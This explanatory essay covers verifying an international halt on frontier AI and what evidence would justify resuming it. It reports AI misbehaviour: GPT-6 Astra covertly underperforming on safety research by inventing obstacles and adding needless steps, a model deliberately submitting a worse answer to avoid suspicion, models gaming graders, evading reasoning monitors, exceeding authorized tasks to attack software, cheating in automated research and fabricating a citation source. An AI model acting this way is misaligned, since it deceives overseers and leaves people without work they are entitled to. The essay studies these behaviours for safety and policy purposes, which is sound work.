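A secure processor could sit beside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the contents of its memory with the declared job, or stop it from working without a current licence. Existing chips could be fitted with these processors, whereas safeguards built into the chip would spread only as new chips replaced old ones. If chipmakers started work on a built-in safeguard in early 2027, it would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

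Some of the technology for checking these limits already exists. Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed report of the software it has loaded, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that this security system did not yet work across many chips at once. The Chip Security Act, a much simpler measure that a House committee passed in 2026, would require location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

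Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had built a secret weakness into the devices. They would also worry about who issues the licences, because the issuer could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. That protects against one hostile government, but it also lets a violator's ally block enforcement.

### Watching for forbidden research

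Research is harder to check than chip use, because much of it takes place in people's heads and on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help. It considers violations by secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources.

Inspectors would concentrate on people and organizations able to advance the frontier. That could mean thousands of people, if only technical staff at the leading companies are counted, or tens of millions, if every software engineer is. The paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate.

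Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to declare themselves and host full-time auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has hosted resident inspectors since 1978. AI tools would scan the companies' code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations. The companies would register research plans in advance, and employees from different divisions would regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. These statements take little effort, but according to the paper they would probably be useless against a highly competent violator.

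To find secret projects, inspectors would interview researchers and officials, perhaps while someone from the interviewee's own country oversees. They could search buildings, files and computers with a warrant from an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and receive money, and their families could receive asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects to people who report financial crimes, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

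Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each member has a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 50 people has a 64% chance of being reported that year, and one with five people has about a 10% chance. Carefully chosen staff might be far less likely to talk. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for well over a decade. AI agents also make whistleblowers less useful, because when agents do most of the research, few people are involved who could report it.

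According to the paper, there is no known way to reliably find every cluster of fewer than eight H100s. About half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. A team could do such work within MIRI's 16-chip limit, though inspectors reviewing training code at monitored sites might notice if the team later used the new method there. Secret data centres are the hardest problem to solve, because a team that had one could avoid those reviews entirely.

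The paper's guess is that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. This would slow progress a great deal even if inspectors caught few violators. But the guess is about human effort, and a government with hidden chips could replace many of the missing researchers with AI agents.

### How weak checks add up

Suppose a country secretly trains a model on some of the chips in a declared data centre. Every three months, inspectors recompute some of the records, study the power readings, interview staff and collect reports from whistleblowers. Each check has only a 10% chance of exposing the violation.

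If the checks are independent, the probability that all four miss is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so one inspection has a 34% chance of success. The chance that n inspections all miss is 0.66ⁿ, which falls to 19% after a year (four inspections) and 3% after two years.

The checks could also fail together. A security service that coached the staff might have falsified the records and corrupted the sensors too. The last two columns of the table are based on a 10% or 30% chance that the violator has permanently defeated all four checks, with each check's average chance of success still at 10%.

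| Inspections | Caught if checks are independent | Caught with a 10% chance of joint failure | Caught with a 30% chance of joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 2 (six months) | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 (one year) | 81% | 76% | 64% |
| 8 (two years) | 97% | 88% | 69% |

The columns are almost the same after one inspection, so a short trial would not reveal the weakness. After two years the difference is large, and with a 30% chance of joint failure, more inspections could never raise the result above 70%. Governments would gain more from adding a check that fails for different reasons than from repeating the ones they have. This is why Baker and colleagues want largely independent layers of verification, from guards on the chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. They also point out that a violator will choose whatever the system covers worst, so excellent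 monitoring of declared chips does not help against hidden ones.

Inspectors also have to detect violations in time. A site with 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's ban in three days, long before the next quarterly visit. Periodic interviews and searches are suited to finding secret projects that last for years, but large declared sites need continuous monitoring or physical limits.

### False alarms and the certainty needed to sign

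False alarms also add up when checks are repeated. If each of the four checks wrongly flags an honest country 2% of the time, that country has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. Sensors on individual chips would produce far more. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would generate about 270,000 a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, but small runs would then be easier to hide.

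An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, such as recomputing the work from that hour, before anyone makes an accusation. Inspectors also need to check whether the sensor is missing training. They can do this by occasionally running known training on a monitored chip to see whether the sensor detects it, though this does not expose every kind of corrupted recording.

How certain a government must be before it signs depends on what it fears. In the earlier example of a deal between the United States and China, with a 30% danger of catastrophe, the United States would comply only if the chance of detection was at least 89%. Independent checks would pass that level within two years, but checks with a 30% chance of all failing together never would. If a cheater also lost 20 points when caught, the necessary chance would fall to 32%, which even the weaker system would reach after one or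 two inspections, so agreeing on penalties may be quicker than inventing better sensors.

Each government also has to consider how likely its rival is to cheat, though good verification can make up for much of its mistrust. With the same scores and a 35% danger, racing was worth about 55 to the United States, a deal that both sides kept was worth 60, and undetected Chinese cheating left it with 13. Suppose that detected cheating returns both countries to the race. If inspectors catch 69% of violations, the United States should sign if it thinks the chance that China will try to cheat is below about 30%. If they catch 97%, that threshold rises to 79%.

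### Surveillance and espionage

Research limits alone would give governments a power they could use against their critics, and monitoring researchers would add to that power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists measures that include monitoring software on work devices, phone-free offices, lie detectors and sting operations. It also warns of political repression and suggests that some of the measures may prove undesirable.

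Supporters reply that the rules could apply only to people and organizations with unusual expertise or resources, and that software could do most of the screening and report only suspected violations. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing, excluding home computers. These protections are more convincing for a short halt than for one lasting decades, because governments would be tempted to watch smaller clusters and many more people as dangerous research came to need fewer chips.

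Monitoring AI agents instead of researchers raises fewer objections about employees' rights, but it affects everyone who uses a model. To find agents doing forbidden research, software would have to read users' prompts and the models' answers. AI companies already scan these for misuse. Under an agreement, they would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that they were scanning everything, ideally without letting the inspectors read any of it.

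Industrial espionage is just as serious a risk. Inspectors from a rival country would work close to some of the most valuable files in the world, and nobody could take back a stolen model. A halt would make stolen training methods less valuable to companies, which could not use them to train a better product, but more valuable to a government planning to cheat with a secret project.

Governments could protect their secrets by giving inspectors hashes instead of data, and by having a secure cluster report only whether records match. Until those systems exist, governments could rely first on connection limits and switched-off machines, which reveal little, and allow access to code only at sites that raise suspicion. To keep their secrets this way, they would have to accept less certainty or more idle chips.

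Each country will find it hard to trust verification equipment that the other designed alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They could begin with one data centre in each country that runs only open-weight models. Each side could then try to cheat the other's inspectors, who would have no secret models to steal.

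## What would have to be shown before development resumed

Inspectors can confirm that dangerous training has stopped, but they cannot determine when it would be safe to resume. Without a condition for lifting it, a halt would either be permanent or end when people lost patience, which would only postpone the danger. The best-known proposals set quite different conditions, and none includes a reliable way to tell whether the world has met them.

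### Four conditions for going further

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people have signed, for different reasons. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell sees the Statement as a demand for adequate safety measures and not as a ban in the usual sense, so development could one day resume. The actor Stephen Fry thinks a superintelligence would by definition be beyond anyone's understanding or control, in which case the ban would presumably never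 end.

The Statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. An international panel could survey experts, but it would first have to decide who counts as one, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for companies that would profit if development resumed. A real consensus can also be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, cites the nineteenth-century physicists who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Experiments eventually corrected them, but a similar mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it. On the other hand, a minority of experts might reject any evidence, and then the consensus would never be broad enough.

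In a poll the institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. They supported the first condition, but that does not mean they would support building superintelligence once scientists were satisfied. Public support would be the easier condition to fake, because companies or governments could use AI to persuade people. The Statement also does not specify which public has to agree, although the risk would fall on every country.

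The second condition would still matter if alignment were solved, because a superintelligence would then do what its owner wanted, and people may have good reason to fear the owner. Scher and colleagues point out that someone who isn't worried about misalignment at all could still support a halt because of mass unemployment, war or AI-powered police states.

Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment. Their draft gives power over the limits to a council that acts by consensus, so the United States and China would in effect both have to agree that researchers had succeeded. The two governments could accept weak evidence if both badly wanted to resume, but either could keep asking for more evidence if it was content with the halt.

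Plan A has the most detailed programme. According to Scott Alexander's unofficial account on Astral Codex Ten, it would begin in the mid-2030s, once the United States and China had paused with AI at the level of top human experts. Safety would rest mainly on keeping the models in heavily guarded data centres, which would not work for a superintelligence. Billions of copies would then work on alignment, starting with how to reach the point where people could trust them to do good alignment research instead of faking it. After that, they could put in tens of billions of researcher-years. Some would study deliberately misaligned models, and in the best case the copies would replace today's networks with a more mathematical kind of AI whose properties people could prove. Meanwhile, governments would debate what values AI should have and how far it should obey them.

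Alexander allows about ten years for this, though in the scenario governments are confident enough to act by around 2040. They then give aligned AI the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep running everyday policy. Superintelligence has to meet a higher standard, and if the AI advisers said they needed until 2100 to be sure, Alexander would wait. But a government could hardly take its nuclear weapons back from an AI that had only seemed aligned. In Plan A, governments therefore make the irreversible judgement before superintelligence is built, using the lower standard.

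Amodei does not want a halt, so he has no condition for lifting one. He hopes that an extra year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for: running the companies' operations better, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them more thoroughly. All of that is useful, but two years could pass without the research succeeding, so a delay alone would not show that the risk had fallen. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

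| Proposal | What has to be true | Who would judge | How the judges could be fooled | Why it might never happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe, and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named | Experts share a mistake, or AI persuades the public | Some experts or the public never come round |
| MIRI's agreement | Researchers have solved the critical alignment problems | In effect, the US and Chinese governments | Both want to resume and accept weak evidence | The problem is too hard, or one government refuses |
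| Plan A | People are very certain that AI is aligned | Governments, with AI advisers | The AI doing the research misleads them or makes an honest mistake | The deal collapses first |
| Amodei's pacing | Companies have used the extra time well | Companies, outside evaluators and perhaps regulators | The time passes without the research succeeding | Rivals refuse to slow down |

The first three proposals put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, while Amodei would let development continue unless someone finds an unacceptable risk. Most technologies have developed this way. Nobody proved aeroplanes safe before the first flight, and engineers learned a lot from crashes. People who see AI as a normal technology will reasonably ask why it should be different. That depends on whether people could recover from the first serious failure, and they could not if a superintelligence had taken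 control.

None of the four proposals gives a figure for how much risk may remain. For those who count only people now alive, the earlier break-even calculation suggests waiting as long as another year of research would cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the wait should end when the risk has fallen to about 7%. Few people would call that safe, and anyone who gives weight to future generations would want a far lower figure. Whichever threshold is used, someone would have to be able to tell a 7% risk from a 0.1% risk.

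### What a safety case would need

Bowkis and colleagues describe the evidence a developer would need as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so if assessors gave each of a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. Nobody could check calibration for superintelligence by counting failures, as engineers can for aircraft parts.

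The safety case would first need evidence about the system's goals. Good behaviour is weak evidence, because a model with the goals its developers intended and a model whose goal is a high score will act identically as long as good behaviour earns the high score. Their behaviour will differ only when the scoring is wrong or has stopped.

The developer would also need tests that the system cannot recognize and game. Creating them is harder than writing realistic prompts, because the behaviour that matters most is what the system would do with a real chance to take power, and nobody can safely give it one. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what the system would do.

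If a model's behaviour cannot settle the question, researchers have to examine its internals. They would need to understand them well enough to trace a decision to its causes and to have good reason to believe that they would have found any hidden goal. They could test a method for finding hidden goals by having another team plant goals in some models and checking whether the method finds them all.

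The last requirement is a reason to expect good behaviour on work that people cannot check. A superintelligence might propose a drug, a treaty or a design for its own successor that no human expert could follow. Bowkis and colleagues describe two main approaches. Developers could train models on tasks that people can check and rely on the good habits carrying over to the rest (generalization). Or they could use scalable oversight, which breaks a task that is too hard to judge into pieces that people can judge, for example by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human. Bowkis and colleagues find open problems in both. Generalization is hard to predict when nobody can score the final task, and existing oversight methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

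A safety case, like an inspection system, is weaker if its tests can all fail for the same reason. Suppose assessors begin with a 50% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes their tests, and a misaligned one passes each test a quarter of the time. If the tests are independent, five passes reduce the risk to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model can recognize every test and so pass them all. Five passes then leave a risk of about 9%, and fifteen more hardly change it. An assessor who wrongly treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ninety, even if every test result was correct.

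### What tests show about goals

The best recent experiment on models' goals is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks will earn reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming that the automated grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents claiming the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

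The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The team saw a similar but less even trend across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned trivial matters such as whether to use double quotation marks. Preferences that the documents attributed to users and to OpenAI's leadership did not gain influence in the same way.

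For a safety case, the 9% is nearly as worrying as the 87%. A company that tested only the second copy would have seen an honest model, but the model would have stayed honest only as long as it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. There may be no grader able to tell a superintelligence's good work from its bad work, so approval would no longer keep its behaviour in line with what people want.

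Those versions of o3 had not been through safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the figures do not describe the products people use. But safety training might not remove the problem. If it only teaches a model which behaviour graders reward in which situations, the model will score better without its goals changing. In a second experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward strengthened the tendency, raising the model's average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

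The experiment is also good news because it lets researchers measure something they could previously only guess at. A developer could measure the gap throughout training, try different methods and keep those that shrink it. Putting the beliefs into the model's training instead of its instructions also makes the test harder for the model to recognize. When the team told models about a grader's preferences in their instructions, some treated this as a trap and chose the answer that would look good.

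### Models that recognize tests

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, while the two scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since the same score is weaker evidence of alignment when a model more often knows it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

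Researchers caught that by reading the model's written reasoning, which has been one of their best tools but is getting weaker. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes a test in which OpenAI asked models to change how they wrote out their reasoning on more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of medium length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. A model with that much control over its reasoning could keep incriminating thoughts out of it. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

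Other results were better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal work, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was better at resisting attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at avoiding whatever sets off a warning, and these figures alone cannot separate the two. Britain's AI Security Institute found worse behavior in simulations where nothing real was at stake. Astra went beyond its authorized task and completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits. Clear instructions are an encouragingly easy remedy, but they work only for dangers that someone has thought of.

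In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that training o3 against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, had cut the measured rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that drop may have come from the model recognizing the tests. Højmark and colleagues report that the training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

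Real use has also turned up problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for very long tasks ran into failures that none of the existing tests had covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group. Engineers normally make products safe this way. The case is a fair argument for Amodei's position that people learn most from capable models, though the method works only as long as the failures are small enough to survive.

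### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

In November 2026, OpenAI published an investigation that shows how well a leading company can explain its own model. Since August, its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly bad at safety work. It abandoned solutions that worked, added unnecessary steps and described obstacles that did not exist. One project to measure sabotage by AI models was stuck for days until the team switched models.

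To test whether GPT-6 Astra works differently on safety research, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that Astra completed 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like capabilities research and 10% when it looked like safety research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown practically no difference.

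| Runs included | Gap between capabilities and safety work |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs in which Astra's reasoning stated that it would secretly hold back | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs in which its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back. The gap was somehow connected with ethical doubts, which makes some sense because a lot of safety research involves deliberately doing unpleasant things, such as teaching a model to evade its monitors. Telling Astra to be careful increased the gap by half. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was overcautious. It found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

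OpenAI then looked for the cause. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training gave higher scores to secret underperformance than to either an open refusal or a complete job, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was responsible. A set of training examples also made the model more likely to invent restrictions. When researchers subtracted the changes those examples had made to the model's parameters, the gap disappeared and Astra did better at safety work. But further experiments did not show that the examples alone explained the behaviour, so OpenAI still did not know what had caused it.

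People who study alignment disagreed about how serious this was. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects their reactions. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thought the model was uncomfortable with certain tasks and meant no great harm. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help. Nate Soares called it the kind of surprise that shows nobody knows what goes on inside these models.

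Roon is probably right about the motive, and Soares is right about what the episode means for a safety case. The model was dishonest about its work, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and people found out because the tool didn't work and that annoyed them. A safety case for superintelligence would require researchers to explain such behaviour completely, and preferably to predict it before training. According to Højmark and colleagues, methods that read a model's internal activity can already detect some reasoning about graders that the model never writes down, and OpenAI is looking into such monitoring. It could replace some of what researchers are losing as written reasoning becomes less reliable, but it is still far from enough to certify that a model has no hidden goal.

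### Whether AI could do the research itself

If alignment research takes people decades, AI might do it in years. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that it could. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making things up. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for half an hour on one chip and checked the score. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

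The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a test they had not been told about and on models up to 4.7 times as large, mostly without making the models less capable. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety worked on seven of the failures, each spending up to eight hours designing a method for one of them. The agents' best method beat the researchers' methods on all seven. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

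They were also cheap. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full 48-hour run by five agents cost up to $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. In another trial, an agent brought an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment scores on the same ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples.

The comparison with people is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts on each failure, while the humans had one. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 monitored runs (about 38), for example by secretly using test data or resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. The team found these cases and excluded them. The most important limit is that the team chose only failures that already had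 several good tests. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

No such tests exist for most of what a safety case needs. Someone has to decide which questions matter and what an experiment proves, and the results on that kind of judgement are mixed.

*rTaste* (2026) asked models to read a new paper and propose five small, cheap experiments. About three in five of the larger models' proposals were useful. The models were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them, and a team of agents did no better on average than a single agent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people in the same fields went on to do. The agents fell well short of the human level, and groups up to 17 times larger still levelled off far below it. They found the right general directions more easily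 than the concrete methods.

Judging alignment research may be harder still. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. The hardest fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Capabilities research consists mostly of crisp tasks, because a better model gets a better score, while alignment research depends on fuzzy ones. Automation is therefore likely to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

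This hope is circular, because to trust an AI's research on alignment, people need to know that the AI is aligned, or at least that they would notice its mistakes. If they could establish that for a very capable model, they would already have solved much of the problem. Astra has shown that a model can secretly hold back on safety research in particular. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no model did this. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. An AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for, and thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

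In most sciences, researchers can find and correct mistakes later. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system.

The usual answer is to go in small steps, starting with a model people have good reason to trust and having each model help check a successor only slightly more capable than itself. The risk of a mistake grows with each step. Suppose ten steps lie between the trusted model and superintelligence, and each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a misaligned successor. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%. To keep it below 1%, each assessment could be wrong at most about once in a thousand times, and nobody has shown that any assessment is that reliable.

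Some research can be checked without trusting the person or AI that produced it. A computer can check a mathematical proof, for example, so the mathematical kind of AI in Plan A's best case would not require anyone to trust its inventor. People would still have to decide whether the theorem captured what they meant by safe, which is a very fuzzy task. Reviewers could also measure how good they are by mixing in research that a separate team wrote with deliberate hidden errors, and counting how many they catch. That would measure the reliability of at least one step in the process, although the planted errors might be easier to find than natural ones.

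AI help therefore looks most valuable where people can check the results, and there is plenty of such work. Chen and colleagues suggest a sensible division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people then refine what the agents find. The more a plan instead lets agents decide what counts as safe, the more it assumes what it is supposed to show.

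### Years, decades or never

Amodei, the most optimistic of the main participants, expects the right choices to make the risks very small. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes this as the theory that "operational excellence" and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

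The AI Futures Project expects this to take many years. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans, which Lifland calls nebulous, to speed up the work with AI. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades. They point out that developers still cannot stop people from tricking models into breaking their rules, or stop models from cheating on tests and lying to users, and that these problems are far easier than aligning something smarter than its makers.

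Others think the problem has no solution. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has long argued that people could never fully control a superintelligence. Nobody has proved this, and a proof might be as hard to find as a solution. If he is right, a halt that ends only when researchers succeed would never end, and for a long time nobody could tell whether the problem was impossible or just very hard.

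OpenAI's public position now lies between Amodei's and the Project's. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the company does not believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI published this view along with accounts of six new incidents. In one, an agent had the right answer but no web page to cite, so it put the answer online and cited what it had posted.

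The right policy depends on how long the work takes. If two years are enough, companies could make the time by pacing development, perhaps without using up the American lead. If it takes ten, the United States and China would have to agree to wait, and that wait would be close to the longest that a halt based on chips might last. If it takes several decades, they would also need strict controls on research, or enough help from AI to shorten the work. If it is impossible, developers could never meet a safe condition for resuming.

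The 2026 evidence counts against the shortest estimate. Researchers got much better at measuring misbehaviour and training it away, but they were still discovering new kinds by accident, in models that were becoming harder to interpret. Still, aligning a superintelligence may mostly mean fixing a long list of such failures. If Amodei is right, within the next year or two companies should begin to predict how a change in training will affect reward-seeking or honesty before they make it, and to identify the causes of cases like Astra's. If new models keep surprising their developers, another year or two of the same research would be a poor reason to resume.
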